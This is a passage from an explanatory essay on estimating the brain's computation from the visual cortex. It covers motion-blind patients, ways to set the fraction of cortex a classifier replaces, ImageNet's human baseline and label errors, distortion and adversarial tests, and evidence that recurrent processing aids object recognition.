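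LM, who had trouble seeing motion, found it hard to cross a road and avoided watching people's faces as they spoke because their lips seemed to jump. A machine with the same visual abilities would presumably classify photographs as well as a person does, since nothing in a photograph moves, but it would be a poor replacement for the visual cortex.

Few patients provide such clear evidence. *Akinetopsia*, a systematic review by Browne, Krabbendam and Blom (2025), found only 25 clinical cases of motion blindness, many with other symptoms, and only five reports that documented damage to MT. It also suggests that patients may still see slow movement because about 10% of neurons in V1 and its neighbour V2 prefer one direction of motion. *Area V5* describes the converse condition, in which people apparently blinded by damage to V1 can still consciously see some movement. Some motion signals must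 therefore reach the rest of the cortex without passing through V1.

The ability to separate a figure from its background can also fail on its own. When some dots on a screen move together against a background of other dots, most people see the shape the moving dots form. One patient can see and describe the movement but not the shape. Her perception of still pictures is also impaired, but not badly enough to explain why she can't see the shape.

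### Depth, layout, attention and learning

LM overcame her difficulty with pouring by using her intact perception of distance and stopping when the tea was about a centimetre below the rim. A larger study that Zihl and Heywood summarise also suggests that the perception of motion and the perception of depth are partly separate. Of 57 stroke patients, 77% had some impairment of motion vision and 25 had impaired stereopsis, the perception of depth from the difference between the two eyes' images, so at least 19 must have had impaired motion vision but normal stereopsis.

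Reaching for an object and seeing it depend on different brain tissue. Goodale and colleagues note that some people with parietal lobe damage miss targets that they clearly report seeing. In a comparison that Whitwell and colleagues cite, 16 such patients shared an area of damage near the border of the parietal and occipital lobes. Problems with motion vision can also be accompanied by problems with eye movements. The eyes of LM, a patient with impaired motion vision, followed a target smoothly at 4 degrees a second but not at 8.

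The layout of a scene has its own pattern of responses in healthy people. In *Sparse Components Distinguish Visual Pathways & Their Alignment to Neural Networks*, Marvi, Kanwisher and Khosla (2025) analysed fMRI recordings of four people looking at photographs. They broke the responses in each pathway into 20 components without deciding in advance what to look for. In the ventral pathway, some components responded mainly to scenes, and others to faces, bodies, food or text. The lateral pathway, which some neuroscientists count as a third, had components for groups of people interacting, hand actions, implied motion and the space within arm's reach. The dorsal components were harder to interpret, perhaps because the dorsal pathway guides movement and the participants were lying still in a scanner.

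Attention changes what a neuron responds to even when the image stays the same. If two objects lie inside the receptive field of a V4 neuron, the neuron responds mostly to the one the monkey is attending to. According to DiCarlo and colleagues, attention usually affects IT neurons less than changing the image does, though they mention exceptions. Reproducing the effect in a network could take little extra computation. For a unit with 1,000 inputs, multiplying the output by one more number to represent attention would add only 0.05%. Deciding what to attend to may take much more computation.

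The visual cortex also keeps learning, whereas developers usually fix a classifier's weights before they use it. DiCarlo and colleagues cite evidence that IT neurons use the order in which images arrive to learn to tolerate changes in an object's appearance, since two images in quick succession usually show the same object. Training an artificial network on an image takes about three times as many FLOP as only processing it, because the program also has to calculate how to change each weight. A classifier that learned from every image in this way would therefore need about three times its usual FLOP/s, though the brain may learn by a method that takes less computation.

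### Running, reward and expectation

Some activity in the visual cortex has little to do with the image. In 2010, Cristopher Niell and Michael Stryker recorded from V1 in mice on a rotating ball. When a mouse began to run, most neurons' responses to the same image more than doubled, but the neurons still preferred the same images. In 2006, Marshall Shuler and Mark Bear found that after an image had repeatedly preceded a reward, many V1 neurons in rats came to signal when the reward was due.

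Carlsmith gives two further examples from mice. In one study, experimenters tracked the spontaneous movements of mice viewing ImageNet photographs, and found that the same V1 neurons carried information about both the photographs and the movements. In the other, mice ran along a virtual corridor with identical landmarks in two places. V1 responded differently to the two landmarks, so its activity depended on where the mouse thought it was. He also cites an fMRI study of expectation in people. A grating shown at one angle and then another can seem to rotate between them. Researchers detected the intermediate angle in V1's activity, although it never appeared on the screen.

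The effects of movement seem to be much smaller in primates. Talluri, Kang and colleagues (2023), in *Activity in primate visual cortex is minimally driven by spontaneous movements*, recorded from macaques while tracking movements of the face and body. Activity in the visual cortex varied with movement, but mostly because movement changed the image on the retina. The macaques sat in place, which might have hidden effects that appear when an animal walks. But Li, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Active gaze behavior organizes V1 activity in freely-moving marmosets*, found something similar in marmosets that could move freely. V1 activity followed the rhythm of their gaze, and most of this effect disappeared when they had nothing to see.

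Primate V1 does more than respond passively, though. *Latency shortening with enhanced sparseness and responsiveness in V1* compared monkeys that moved their own eyes around a scene with monkeys that saw scenes flash up. When the monkeys moved their own eyes, more neurons responded, and they responded sooner. The paper attributes this to prediction by higher areas, having found that stronger contrast didn't explain it.

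For estimates about human vision, the primate results are the better guide, and they give little reason to think that a large share of the visual cortex is devoted to tracking the body. Even the effect in mice might take little computation to imitate. If running doubles a neuron's response, one multiplication per neuron reproduces it, although a signal about the animal's position requires a system that works out the position.

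### What the coverage fraction should measure

Carlsmith considers this variety of functions a central problem for the functional method, which works best if each piece of brain has its own task. Several of the experts he consulted think the brain isn't divided up that way. Konrad Kording, who co-wrote the microprocessor study, told him that the traditional view, in which V1 detects edges and V4 picks out colours and curves, is dying. The neuroscientist Adam Marblestone did not think it obvious that the visual cortex should count as an object detector. It might, for example, be modelling how one state of the world leads to another. Kate Storrs, who studies vision with neural networks, said that naming the main object is a tiny portion of what the visual system can do, and emphasised understanding the world as a three-dimensional space to move through. She also cautioned that vision is less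 rich than it seems, since people don't see sharply or in colour at the edge of the visual field.

If these experts are right, no piece of tissue exists only to recognise objects, and f can't be the size of such a piece. It can still be a ratio of two amounts of computation:

f = FLOP/s needed for the machine's task alone / FLOP/s needed for everything the region does

Suppose a region's whole job needs 100 units of computation. Recognition alone would need 80 units and the region's other functions alone would need 50, but the two share 30 units of early processing. A machine that only recognises objects uses 80 units, so f has to be 0.8 for the formula to give the correct total of 100.

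Carlsmith also mentions thinking about the share in terms of how much smaller the region could be if evolution rebuilt it without the task. In this example, removing recognition saves only 50 units. Using 0.5 as f would give a total of 160, which is too high because it counts the shared processing more than once. The patients show that some functions separate in later areas, but DF's V1 is largely intact, and LM's presumably is too, so their cases are compatible with a lot of sharing early in visual processing.

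### Area, neurons, tasks and variance

The simplest way to set f is to measure the area of cortex in each pathway. If the ventral pathway covered half of the visual cortex, f for object recognition would be at most 0.5. This assumes that every square millimetre does the same amount of computation and that each area belongs to one pathway, but V1 and V2 serve both. The ventral pathway also handles scenes, text and the position of objects, so area can suggest only an upper limit for f.

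Counting neurons corrects for how tightly they are packed. A study of chimpanzees that Carlsmith cites found that V1 is 1.2 times as dense as V2 and up to 3.5 times as dense as other parts of the cortex. But the counts are uncertain. A 1995 estimate gives human V1 about 280 million neurons, while two recent estimates for chimpanzees, whose brains are much smaller, are 675 million and about 1.4 billion. An estimator must also decide which neurons to count. DiCarlo and colleagues report that a weighted sum of the activity of a few hundred IT neurons can identify test objects with high accuracy. Counting only those neurons would make f very small, but those neurons depend on all the processing before them, just as the *Donkey Kong* transistors depended on the rest of the chip.

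An estimator could instead list the tasks and count how many the machine performs. If the visual cortex's functions are object recognition, motion, depth, segmentation, texture, scene layout, reaching, eye movements, attention and learning, then object recognition is one of ten and f would be 0.1. Separating reaching from grasping and fast motion from slow motion makes it one of twelve, or 0.083. No fact about the brain determines how to divide the list. Tasks also take different amounts of computation. EfficientDet-D7, a network that finds and locates several objects in an image, needs 3e11 FLOP per image, 300 times as many as the classifier EfficientNet-B2. The detector's much larger input images account for some of the difference, but a large gap remains.

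Variance explained has the advantage that experimenters can measure it. Carlsmith makes a rough calculation for V1 from a study of 307 neurons in monkeys. In about half of them, the image accounted for at least 15% of the variance in firing, and in those it accounted for 28% on average. Networks trained to recognise objects could predict about half of that. If the remaining neurons count as zero, the networks explain:

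0.5 × 0.28 × 0.5 = 0.07, or 7% of the variance

Using this figure as f assumes that a neuron's variance is proportional to its computation, and that all the variance the networks don't predict reflects other useful work, though much of it may be noise. If f were instead the share of explainable variance predicted in the neurons that responded reliably, the same recordings would give 50%, which is seven times as high. Kording also pointed out that such a figure can mean little, since you could explain half of the variance in a computer's transistors just by noticing that the computer is off at night.

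Carlsmith also suggests measuring the share of a region's spikes, or of the energy it uses for signalling, that a task causes. This would partly count neurons that nobody can assign to a single task. But when someone looks at a mug, the same V1 spikes may help them name it, locate it and pick it up, and measuring energy can't divide those spikes among the three tasks.

### Carlsmith's comparison with V1

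Carlsmith chose his values by judgement. His highest value assumes that tasks like image classification use 10% of the capacity of the whole visual cortex. His middle value is 1% of the visual cortex, and his lowest is 1% of V1. By his neuron counts, V1 has about 30% of the neurons in the visual cortex, so the lowest value is about 0.3% of the whole and the range spans a factor of about 33.

The comparison with V1 alone came from Dario Amodei, then a technical adviser to Open Philanthropy, who considered it conservative. A classifier plausibly covers some of what V4 and IT do as well, so crediting it with only part of V1 should understate what it captures and make the brain estimate too high. The comparison is also conservative because it counts the FLOP of every layer, although the units that resemble V1's edge detectors are in the classifier's early layers.

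Neither point shows that 1% of V1 is low enough. Carlsmith doesn't go lower because he thinks the share should be large enough to explain why researchers can see similarities between networks and the visual cortex in fMRI and spike recordings. But a network could share V1's edge detectors, and so resemble it closely, while missing functions that take far more computation. Carlsmith is uneasy about the whole exercise. Adapting an analogy from Nick Beckstead, he asks what fraction of a horse's legs a wheelbarrow automates. That question may have no answer, even one as loose as "at least a millionth". As a ratio of two amounts of computation, f does have an answer in principle, because both amounts exist once someone has specified the tasks, but nobody knows the second.

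None of these methods gives a defensible value of f for the visual cortex. Variance explained comes closest to a number that another laboratory could check, but it measures how well a network predicts activity, and the same data gave both 7% and 50%. A better approach would be to build machines for the missing functions and add up their FLOP/s, letting them share early layers where possible. Suppose a classifier needs 1e10 FLOP/s, including 4e9 for early layers that nine other functions can share, and each of those nine needs another 6e9. The total is 6.4e10 FLOP/s, and f is about 0.16. If one of the nine needs as much as EfficientDet-D7 running ten times a second, the total rises to about 3e12 FLOP/s and f falls to about 0.003, the same as Carlsmith's lowest value. The result depends much more on the function that needs the most compute than on the number of functions. The total would still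 leave out any functions of the visual cortex that nobody has identified, but engineers could improve it one function at a time.

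## Image classification accuracy as the test of a match

People who base their estimates on the visual cortex usually test the machine on ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs. If a network labels the photographs about as accurately as a person does, they treat it as doing the same task and put its FLOP/s into the formula. The human score used for comparison is based on very little data, and a modest change in the required accuracy can change the FLOP/s by a factor of thousands.

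### The 1,000-category test

ImageNet contains over 14 million photographs in more than 20,000 categories. An annual contest that began in 2010 used 1,000 of these categories. According to *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014), teams trained their programs on the same 1.2 million photographs, and the organisers scored the programs on 100,000 others. Each photograph had only one correct label, even if it showed several objects. The categories included "hook", "velvet", "restaurant" and more than 120 kinds of dog.

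Each program made five guesses per photograph, and its top-5 error was the share of photographs whose correct label was not among them. The winning top-5 error fell from 28.2% in 2010 to 2.25% in 2017, when the organisers retired the contest, according to *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026). Researchers now more often report top-1 accuracy, which counts only the first guess.

### One annotator's score

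To get a human score, Russakovsky and colleagues built a web page that showed a photograph beside the list of 1,000 categories, with 13 example pictures for each. Untrained people found the task extremely hard, mainly because they didn't know which categories existed, so the team relied on two people who practised first. One practised on 500 photographs, then labelled 1,500 with a top-5 error of 5.1%. The other practised on 100, then labelled 258 with an error of 12.0%. GoogLeNet, the network that won in 2014, had an error of 6.8% on the same 1,500 photographs that the first person labelled.

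The better annotator's 5.1% error rate became the standard human score. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* draws on the same experiment. In 2015, *Delving Deep into Rectifiers* reported the first published result below 5.1%, but added that this did not show that machines are generally better than people at recognising objects.

"Human level" on ImageNet therefore means about as accurate as one person who had practised. That person was tested on 1,500 photographs, so sampling error alone means their true error rate could be between about 4% and 6%. The difference between people is larger than this uncertainty, since the second annotator's error rate was more than twice as high.

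The annotators also took about a minute per photograph, during which they could search the list and compare examples. Core object recognition allows less than 200 milliseconds of viewing. If EfficientNet-B2, the classifier in Carlsmith's estimate, also had a minute per photograph, it would need about 1.7e7 FLOP/s instead of 1e10.

Many of the human errors had little to do with eyesight. Of the first annotator's 76 errors, Russakovsky and colleagues attribute 28 to confusing similar breeds or species and 18 to overlooking a category. A dog breeder with more practice might have avoided many of these errors without seeing any better. Most people never learn to tell 120 kinds of dog apart, so a classifier does some things that most people's visual cortex does not, and it also fails to do many things that the visual cortex does.

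### Wrong labels and the highest honest score

The labels are less reliable than the contest's organisers thought. Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026), in *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, had seven trained annotators relabel the 50,000 photographs that researchers use to compare networks. They found that about 12% of the original labels were wrong, including those on the 3.8% of photographs that show nothing from any of the 1,000 categories, and that a third of the photographs have more than one valid label. One photograph labelled "pier" shows a suspension bridge and a cliff. A snake labelled as a Saharan horned viper is a sidewinder, an American species that looks almost the same. Russakovsky and colleagues had estimated that 0.3% of labels were wrong, but they found these while inspecting errors, so they would have missed cases where the annotator and GoogLeNet both agreed with a wrong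 label.

If 12% of the labels are wrong, someone who never made a mistake could agree with the original labels on at most 88% of the photographs. Even reaching 88% would require guessing which of several objects a label referred to. A network can score higher by repeating the labellers' mistakes. EVA-02, the most accurate network that Volkov and colleagues tested, seems to do this. Their breakdown of its scores implies that when the original label was wrong but a correct one existed, EVA-02 gave the wrong original label at least a third of the time. It may have learned the dataset's labelling habits, or it may confuse the same animals and objects as the original labellers did.

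With the corrected labels, and excluding photographs with no valid label, EVA-02's first guess was right for 91.4% of photographs in the spring of 2026. GPT-5.4 and Qwen3-VL, multimodal models that handle both text and images, scored 77.6% and 77.0%. With the original labels, GPT-5.4 scored only 72.5%, below the roughly 80% of the much smaller EfficientNet-B2, even though GPT-5.4 can also read, describe and answer questions about a picture and EfficientNet-B2 cannot. On 284 photographs where recognising the object meant reading text, GPT-5.4's accuracy rose to 87%, while that of EfficientNetV2, a later relative of EfficientNet-B2, fell from 89% to 82%.

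Scene description tests also show improvements in multimodal models that ImageNet scores do not capture. *Evolution of Accuracy and Visual-Cognitive Errors in a Decade of Vision-Language AI* (2026) found that, in a set of difficult scenes, models from before the multimodal era often misidentified objects or recognised them but left them out of the description. The newer models left out few relevant objects, though one mistook a lamp for a second gun.

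Volkov and colleagues also describe an earlier comparison on difficult photographs. In about half of the cases where GPT-4o, an older multimodal model, disagreed with trained annotators, the annotators accepted the model's answer or added it to their own. People are therefore no longer a dependable source of correct answers.

### Distorted photographs

Russakovsky and colleagues found that GoogLeNet's errors often involved image features that gave the annotator no trouble. In 22 cases the object was small or thin, such as an ant on a stem. Another 13 photographs had colour or contrast filters, and six showed a drawing, statue or other abstract version of the object. Later experiments confirmed that networks trained on clean photographs were much worse than people at recognising noisy or blurred ones.

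A standard test, ImageNet-C, adds noise, blur, simulated weather and other distortions to ImageNet photographs. Newer networks do well on it, but many trained on huge collections of web images that already include blurred and noisy pictures. *LAION-C* (Li, Klein and colleagues, 2025) therefore introduces six distortions that rarely occur online. One rebuilds the photograph as a mosaic of other pictures, another cuts it into bent vertical strips, and a third covers it with overlapping shapes. Each distortion has five strengths, ranging from one that barely affects recognition to one that makes it almost impossible.

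The researchers reduced the task to 16 broad categories, such as dog, chair and boat, so nobody needed to know breeds. They tested 58 vision models on more than 130,000 images. In a dark laboratory, 19 people completed 11,400 trials in total, with 2.5 seconds to look at each image and two more seconds to answer. The best models matched or beat the best people, which reversed the earlier result.

This is a much better comparison than the original ImageNet baseline because it used more people, controlled their viewing time and avoided specialist categories. But 2.5 seconds of viewing allows several eye movements, so the test covers more than core object recognition. The result also applies only to the best models, since scores varied widely between models. A network with the same ImageNet accuracy as a person might still fail badly on the mosaics.

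### Texture, viewpoint and background

In 2019, Robert Geirhos and colleagues made pictures that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat's outline filled with elephant skin. When people named one of the two objects, they chose the one matching the shape about 96% of the time. ResNet-50, a smaller version of ResNet-152, did so about 22% of the time. The researchers then trained the same kind of network on photographs repainted in the styles of random paintings, which made texture a poor guide to the object. This network chose the shape about 81% of the time.

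Retraining on different pictures closed most of the gap between the network and people, and the retrained network used exactly as many FLOP per image as the original. So when a classifier fails a test that people pass, an estimator can't assume that a machine able to pass would need more FLOP/s.

Models are still somewhat less accurate on toys, drawings and other imitations. Among photographs with one valid label, Volkov and colleagues found that accuracy on these imitations was about 4 percentage points below average for EVA-02, 10 points for EfficientNetV2 and 2 points for GPT-5.4. They did not test people on the same photographs, so these drops do not show how far the models are from human performance.

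A network can also rely on texture without grouping textures as people do. *Perceptual misalignment of texture representations in convolutional neural networks* (de Paolis, Anselmi and colleagues, 2026) used the internal activity of each of 12 networks trained on ImageNet to sort 5,640 texture images into 47 groups. It then compared these groups with categories that people had chosen, such as "striped" and "woven". A perfect match would have given about 5.5 bits of information about the human categories, but the best network gave about 2.7. Networks that better predicted people's behaviour in object recognition did not match the human categories any better (correlation −0.03). With only 12 networks, all older designs, the study could have missed a moderate relationship.

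Unusual viewpoints and backgrounds also lowered networks' accuracy. ObjectNet, a set of photographs from 2019, shows household objects at odd angles and in unusual places, such as a chair lying on its side. Networks of the time scored 40 to 45 percentage points lower on it than on ImageNet. Volkov and colleagues estimate that at least 436 of the 18,574 ObjectNet photographs they checked (2.3%) have wrong labels. That is far too few to explain the drop. Li and colleagues report that recent models' scores on ImageNet-era tests of unfamiliar images are levelling off near the maximum.

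Volkov and colleagues tested the use of background more directly by cutting each labelled object out of its photograph. EVA-02's accuracy fell from 91.4% to 58.0%, and the accuracy of Gemma 4, a multimodal model, fell from 75.4% to 59.7%. Many of these crops were tiny. When they enlarged each crop as far as possible without including another labelled object, EVA-02 still scored 13.6 points lower than on whole photographs. People use context too, and Russakovsky and colleagues suggest that a person can identify a mostly hidden quill from a few feathers near someone's hand. These results therefore show that the networks depend on context, but not that they depend on it more than people do.

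### Adversarial changes

An adversarial change is a small alteration calculated to make a network give the wrong answer. In a 2014 paper, Ian Goodfellow and colleagues altered the pixels of a panda photograph by less than 1% of the brightness range, and GoogLeNet's answer changed from "panda" with 58% confidence to "gibbon" with 99% confidence. The two pictures look identical to a person.

The method works because many tiny changes add up. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has about 150,000 input values. Suppose raising or lowering a value by one unit changes the score for "gibbon" by 0.01 on average. If the attacker moves every value by 0.004 in whichever direction raises the score, the score rises by 150,000 × 0.004 × 0.01 = 6, which could easily change the answer.

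The attacker usually needs to know the strength of the network's connections to work out whether to raise or lower each pixel's value. Nobody has that information for a person's brain, so the comparison is not entirely fair. Developers can make networks more resistant by adding altered images to the training data. This doesn't itself increase the FLOP per image, but larger networks tend to benefit more from it. So if the match criterion includes resistance to such attacks, the required FLOP/s could rise, but nobody knows by how much.

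### Agreement on which images are hard

Two systems with the same accuracy can fail on different images. Li and colleagues measure this with error consistency, κ, which compares how often two observers are both right or both wrong with how often that would happen by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If two observers are each right 90% of the time and their errors are unrelated, they will both be right or both be wrong on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of images. Their κ is 0 at that level of agreement and 1 if they fail on exactly the same images.

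Russakovsky and colleagues reported enough counts to calculate κ for the original human baseline. Of the 1,500 photographs, the first annotator and GoogLeNet were both right on 1,352 and both wrong on 30, while only the annotator was right on 72 and only GoogLeNet on 46. They agreed on 92.1%, compared with 88.8% expected by chance, so κ is about 0.30. For the two annotators, κ is about 0.23 on the 204 photographs they both labelled. By this measure, GoogLeNet's errors resembled the first annotator's at least as much as the second annotator's did.

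Problems with the labels weaken this result, which would otherwise strongly favour classifiers. Some of the shared errors came from wrong labels or from photographs with several objects, where any observer is likely to miss the labelled one. These two causes account for 17 of the first annotator's errors. If GoogLeNet made all 17 as well, excluding them reduces κ to about 0.14. The figure for the two people is also unreliable, since they shared only five errors.

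In 2020, Geirhos and colleagues tested error consistency with simpler categories and controlled images. Networks with quite different designs tended to fail on the same images, while a network's agreement with people was little better than chance. This suggests that the networks of that time used different cues from people. It is weaker evidence about FLOP/s, because the texture experiment showed that training can change which cues a network uses without changing how much it computes.

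### The cost of the last few points

EfficientNet-B2 has a top-5 error of about 5%, almost the same as the practised annotator's, and needs about 1e10 FLOP/s for ten images a second. A forum estimate that also starts from image classification instead matches V1 to CoAtNet-7, a network with about 2.5 billion adjustable weights and a top-1 accuracy of about 91%. CoAtNet-7 uses 2.6e12 FLOP per image, or 2.6e13 FLOP/s at the same rate. With the same S and f, the second choice makes the brain estimate 2,600 times higher for nominally the same task. (Published figures for such networks often count a multiplication and an addition as one operation. Counting them separately would double both numbers and leave the ratio unchanged.)

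CoAtNet-7's images have about four times as many pixels, and other differences account for the remaining factor of roughly 670. With all this extra computation, the share of wrong first guesses falls from about 20% to about 9%. If errors fell by the same proportion with every tenfold increase in FLOP, each increase would remove about a fifth of them, and halving them would take about a thousand times as much computation. Two networks with different designs and training data can't establish such a rule, but they do show that higher accuracy can require far more computation.

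The last percentage points of accuracy take a lot of computation, partly because the photographs that smaller networks get wrong have little in common. A small network can recognise a large, typical object in the middle of the frame. Most of the other photographs require narrower knowledge, and learning to separate two breeds of terrier does little to help with snakes. A bigger network can learn more of these distinctions, but a standard one does the full computation for every photograph, including the easy ones. If a program could identify the 80% of photographs that EfficientNet-B2 gets right and send only the others to CoAtNet-7, the average would fall to about 5e11 FLOP per image, a fifth of what CoAtNet-7 uses alone.

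Wrong labels make the last percentage points of accuracy even less meaningful. If Volkov and colleagues' corrections are right, an observer who made no mistakes would score below 91% on all 50,000 photographs, and at least three of CoAtNet-7's percentage points must then come from agreeing with wrong labels. An estimator who requires 91% therefore counts computation that has nothing to do with seeing well.

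Better network designs reduce the compute needed to reach a given accuracy. ResNet-152, from 2015, uses about 1e10 FLOP per image. EfficientNet-B2, from 2019, is slightly more accurate and uses a tenth as much. A brain estimate based on the older network would therefore be ten times higher, for reasons unrelated to the brain. Estimates based on the most accurate network available will tend to rise over time, while estimates based on the network that reaches a fixed accuracy with the least compute will fall. The second approach makes more sense, because the aim is to find how many FLOP/s are enough.

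Training complicates this comparison further. According to the figures in the two estimates, CoAtNet-7 took about 2e23 FLOP to train, 20,000 times as much as ResNet-152. More or better training can also make a small network more accurate, so a network may need little compute to run partly because it used a lot in training. Designers have also tuned their networks to ImageNet for years, so an architecture that is efficient there may be less efficient on other visual tasks.

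### The case for task accuracy

People who use these estimates mostly want to know when machines could do particular kinds of work. A program that can spot tumours in scans as reliably as a radiologist is equally useful whether or not its units behave like neurons in V4. Accuracy is also easy to check, because another laboratory can run the same network on the same images without recording from an animal.

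A machine can also pass a test of accuracy using methods that take less computation than the brain's. Carlsmith lists several constraints on evolution that matter less to engineers. Brains have to grow from a limited genome, fit inside a skull, run on little energy, and work with slow, unreliable cells. Some of what neurons do may exist only to cope with these limits. Requiring a machine to copy all of it could lead us to greatly overestimate the computation the task needs. The V100 chip has about 2e10 transistors and runs at about 1e9 cycles a second. Carlsmith calculates that counting one FLOP per transistor per cycle would give 2e19 FLOP/s, about 200,000 times what the chip can actually perform.

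The main objection is that accuracy measures performance only on the test images. Two networks can reach 80% on ImageNet even if one depends heavily on background and texture and the other doesn't. Still photographs also don't test motion vision or grasping. Finally, accuracy does little to justify scaling the result up to the rest of the brain.

These are good reasons to reject ImageNet's 5.1% as proof of a match, but a better accuracy test would address most of them without a different kind of criterion. Such a test would use corrected labels, broad categories, unfamiliar distortions and many people, given the viewing time the estimate assumes. LAION-C already meets most of these conditions. Its 58 models include both small and large networks, so one could look for the model that equals the average participant with the fewest FLOP per image. That FLOP count would be a far better basis for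 estimating the compute needed to recognise objects than the count for either EfficientNet-B2 or CoAtNet-7.

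## Recurrence, response timing and video

Most image classifiers are feedforward networks. They take one still photograph, compute each layer once from the layer before, and give one answer. The visual cortex receives continuous signals from two moving eyes, and its response depends partly on its recent activity. Lateral connections link neurons within an area, and feedback connections run from later areas to earlier ones, for example from IT to V4. A network with either kind of connection is recurrent, because activity can return to units it has already passed through.

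According to *Recurrent issues with deep neural network models of visual recognition*, every feedforward connection in the ventral pathway has at least one lateral or feedback connection running in parallel. *Recurrent Convolutional Neural Networks* adds that feedforward and feedback connections are about equally dense. A comparison with a feedforward classifier therefore ignores a large share of the wiring. This omission makes an estimate of FLOP/s too low only if the ignored connections do computation that the classifier doesn't do in some other way.

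### The time course of a response

After an image appears, the photoreceptors take several tens of milliseconds to respond fully. Kietzmann, Spoerer and colleagues (2019), in *Recurrence is required to capture the representational dynamics*, measured the brain's subsequent response in people using MEG, which records the weak magnetic fields that brain activity produces around the head. Information about simple features such as edges appeared in V1 and neighbouring areas about 40 milliseconds after the image did, and peaked at about 100 milliseconds.

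*Evidence that recurrent circuits are critical* (Kar, Kubilius and colleagues, 2019) cites an older estimate that the stages of the ventral pathway are roughly 10 to 15 milliseconds apart. At that rate, the three steps from V1 through V2 and V4 to IT would take 30 to 45 milliseconds, and the first signals would reach IT about 70 to 85 milliseconds after the image appears. Kar and colleagues treat activity in monkey IT from about 90 to 120 milliseconds as the result of this first pass.

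*How plausible is a subcortical account of rapid visual recognition?* reports that people can signal that a scene contains an animal 250 milliseconds after it appears, and that their eyes can move selectively after only 100 to 120 milliseconds. Since starting an eye movement also takes time, the brain must have some information about the category even earlier. Many researchers concluded from this speed that a single feedforward pass is enough for core object recognition. But *Early recurrent feedback facilitates visual object recognition under challenging conditions* cites evidence that feedback from one visual area can affect the area below it within 10 milliseconds, so a fast response doesn't rule out recurrence.

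*Neural dynamics at successive stages of the ventral visual stream* points out that IT's activity also keeps changing while the image stays still. An ordinary classifier has only one set of outputs per image, so it can't reproduce these changes. A match criterion would detect this difference if it used IT's response every 10 milliseconds, but not if it used IT's average response over time.

### Images that AlexNet fails to recognise

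Kar and colleagues looked for images that monkeys and people recognise easily but a feedforward network does not, because these seemed the most likely to need recurrence. They used 1,320 images of ten kinds of object, including bears, cars and faces. Some were computer-generated objects on unrelated backgrounds, others were photographs, and some objects were partly hidden. Two monkeys and 88 people did the task. Each image appeared for 100 milliseconds, and the viewer then chose between two objects. The researchers trained simple classifiers on the activity of one of the last layers of AlexNet, the feedforward network.

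They scored each image with d′, a measure of how well a viewer distinguishes the right object from the others. A d′ of 0 means guessing, and a d′ of 1.5 means being right about 77% of the time if the viewer has no bias towards either answer. Challenge images were those where the primates' d′ was at least 1.5 higher than AlexNet's, and control images were those where the two differed by no more than 0.4. This gave 266 challenge images and 149 control images.

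The researchers then recorded from 424 sites in the monkeys' IT. For each 10-millisecond window, they fitted a weighted sum of the activity to identify the object, and they noted when its accuracy first matched the monkeys' accuracy. The median time was 115 milliseconds for control images and 145 for challenge images.

IT began responding to both sets of images at practically the same time, as did V4, so the 30-millisecond delay did not come from a late start. When the researchers equalised properties such as contrast across the two sets, a delay of about 24 milliseconds remained. The delay was about 28 milliseconds when the monkeys looked at the images without having to make a choice.

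AlexNet also predicted IT's activity less well at later times after an image appeared. Its features explained 44% of the explainable variance between 90 and 110 milliseconds, but less than 20% after about 150 milliseconds, when the object in many challenge images became decodable from IT's activity. The scores are corrected for noise, so a less reliable signal can't explain the drop.

Thirty milliseconds is enough for at least two more processing stages, by the older timing estimate. Kar and colleagues could not tell whether the extra processing took place in loops within IT, between IT and earlier visual areas, or between IT and other parts of the brain.

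AlexNet is also a weak representative of feedforward networks, since it dates from 2012 and has only eight layers. Networks with more than 20 layers failed on fewer of the images, and their predictions of IT's late activity explained about 6 percentage points more of the variance. IT took even longer on the images they still failed on than on the original challenge images. A small recurrent network, CORnet, also predicted the late activity better than the eight-layer networks. Its later steps matched that activity better than its first ones, as expected if those steps resemble IT's additional processing.

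### Recurrence in the human brain

Kietzmann and colleagues showed 92 pictures to 15 people. For each moment and each group of visual areas, they calculated how different the responses to every pair of pictures were. The difference between responses to animate and inanimate things peaked in the latest areas at about 160 milliseconds and disappeared there by about 200. It then peaked in the middle areas at about 260, while the picture was still on the screen. A single feedforward pass would not produce this order, because signals reach the middle areas first. They also tested whether one area's past activity helped to predict another's and found influence in both directions, though the test didn't rule out a shared input to both areas.

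The researchers then trained networks to reproduce these changes over time, with a 10-millisecond delay from one group of areas to the next. One kind had lateral and feedback connections. The other was feedforward, except that each unit could build up its activity over time, and it had larger filters so that both kinds had about the same number of weights. Kietzmann and colleagues compared how the average difference between pictures rose and fell in the networks and in people:

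| Visual areas | Correlation with people, recurrent network | Correlation with people, feedforward network |
|---|---|---|
| Early (V1 to V3) | 0.95 | 0.83 |
| Middle | 0.93 | 0.59 |
| Late (including IT) | 0.97 | 0.47 |

This comparison is lenient because an average doesn't show which pictures differ, but the recurrent networks also did better when the researchers compared the pairs of pictures at each moment. They also classified new images more accurately, with 74% correct against about 64%. The result is good evidence that recurrence helps when the number of weights is limited, but it doesn't show that a much deeper feedforward network would fail.

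### Experiments that disrupt feedback

Experimenters can try to interrupt recurrent processing by showing a meaningless pattern, called a mask, immediately after an image. In theory, the mask arrives too late to stop the first pass through the visual system but disrupts the feedback that follows. In monkeys, Kar and colleagues found that masks impaired recognition of challenge images more than control images when the images were shown for 34 to 134 milliseconds, but not when they were shown for 267 milliseconds. *Recurrence affects the geometry of visual representations across the ventral visual stream*, a study of people that also used masks, found effects of recurrence first in early visual areas and then in the lateral occipital cortex, a later area that responds to objects. There, recurrence shifted activity from representing moderately complex features of the image towards representing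 more complex ones.

A mask that impairs recognition, however, might have weakened the first pass as well as the feedback. *Ultra-Rapid serial visual presentation reveals dynamics of feedforward and feedback processes* found that showing images more briefly in a rapid stream also disrupted the first pass. Information about an object's category then emerged later, which suggests that recurrent processing was compensating for a poor initial signal.

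Inactivating brain areas with drugs gives more direct evidence. Kar and DiCarlo (2021) temporarily inactivated part of the ventrolateral prefrontal cortex, an area near the front of the brain, in macaques. According to a summary by Wehrheim and Kar, this made the monkeys worse at recognising objects and the objects harder to identify from IT's activity, especially for images whose objects normally become identifiable from that activity late. *The effects of prefrontal cortex inactivation on object responses* describes a similar experiment on the frontal eye field, a prefrontal area that helps to direct attention and eye movements. Inactivating parts of it changed how selectively IT neurons responded to objects while monkeys searched a display, most strongly when distracting objects were present.

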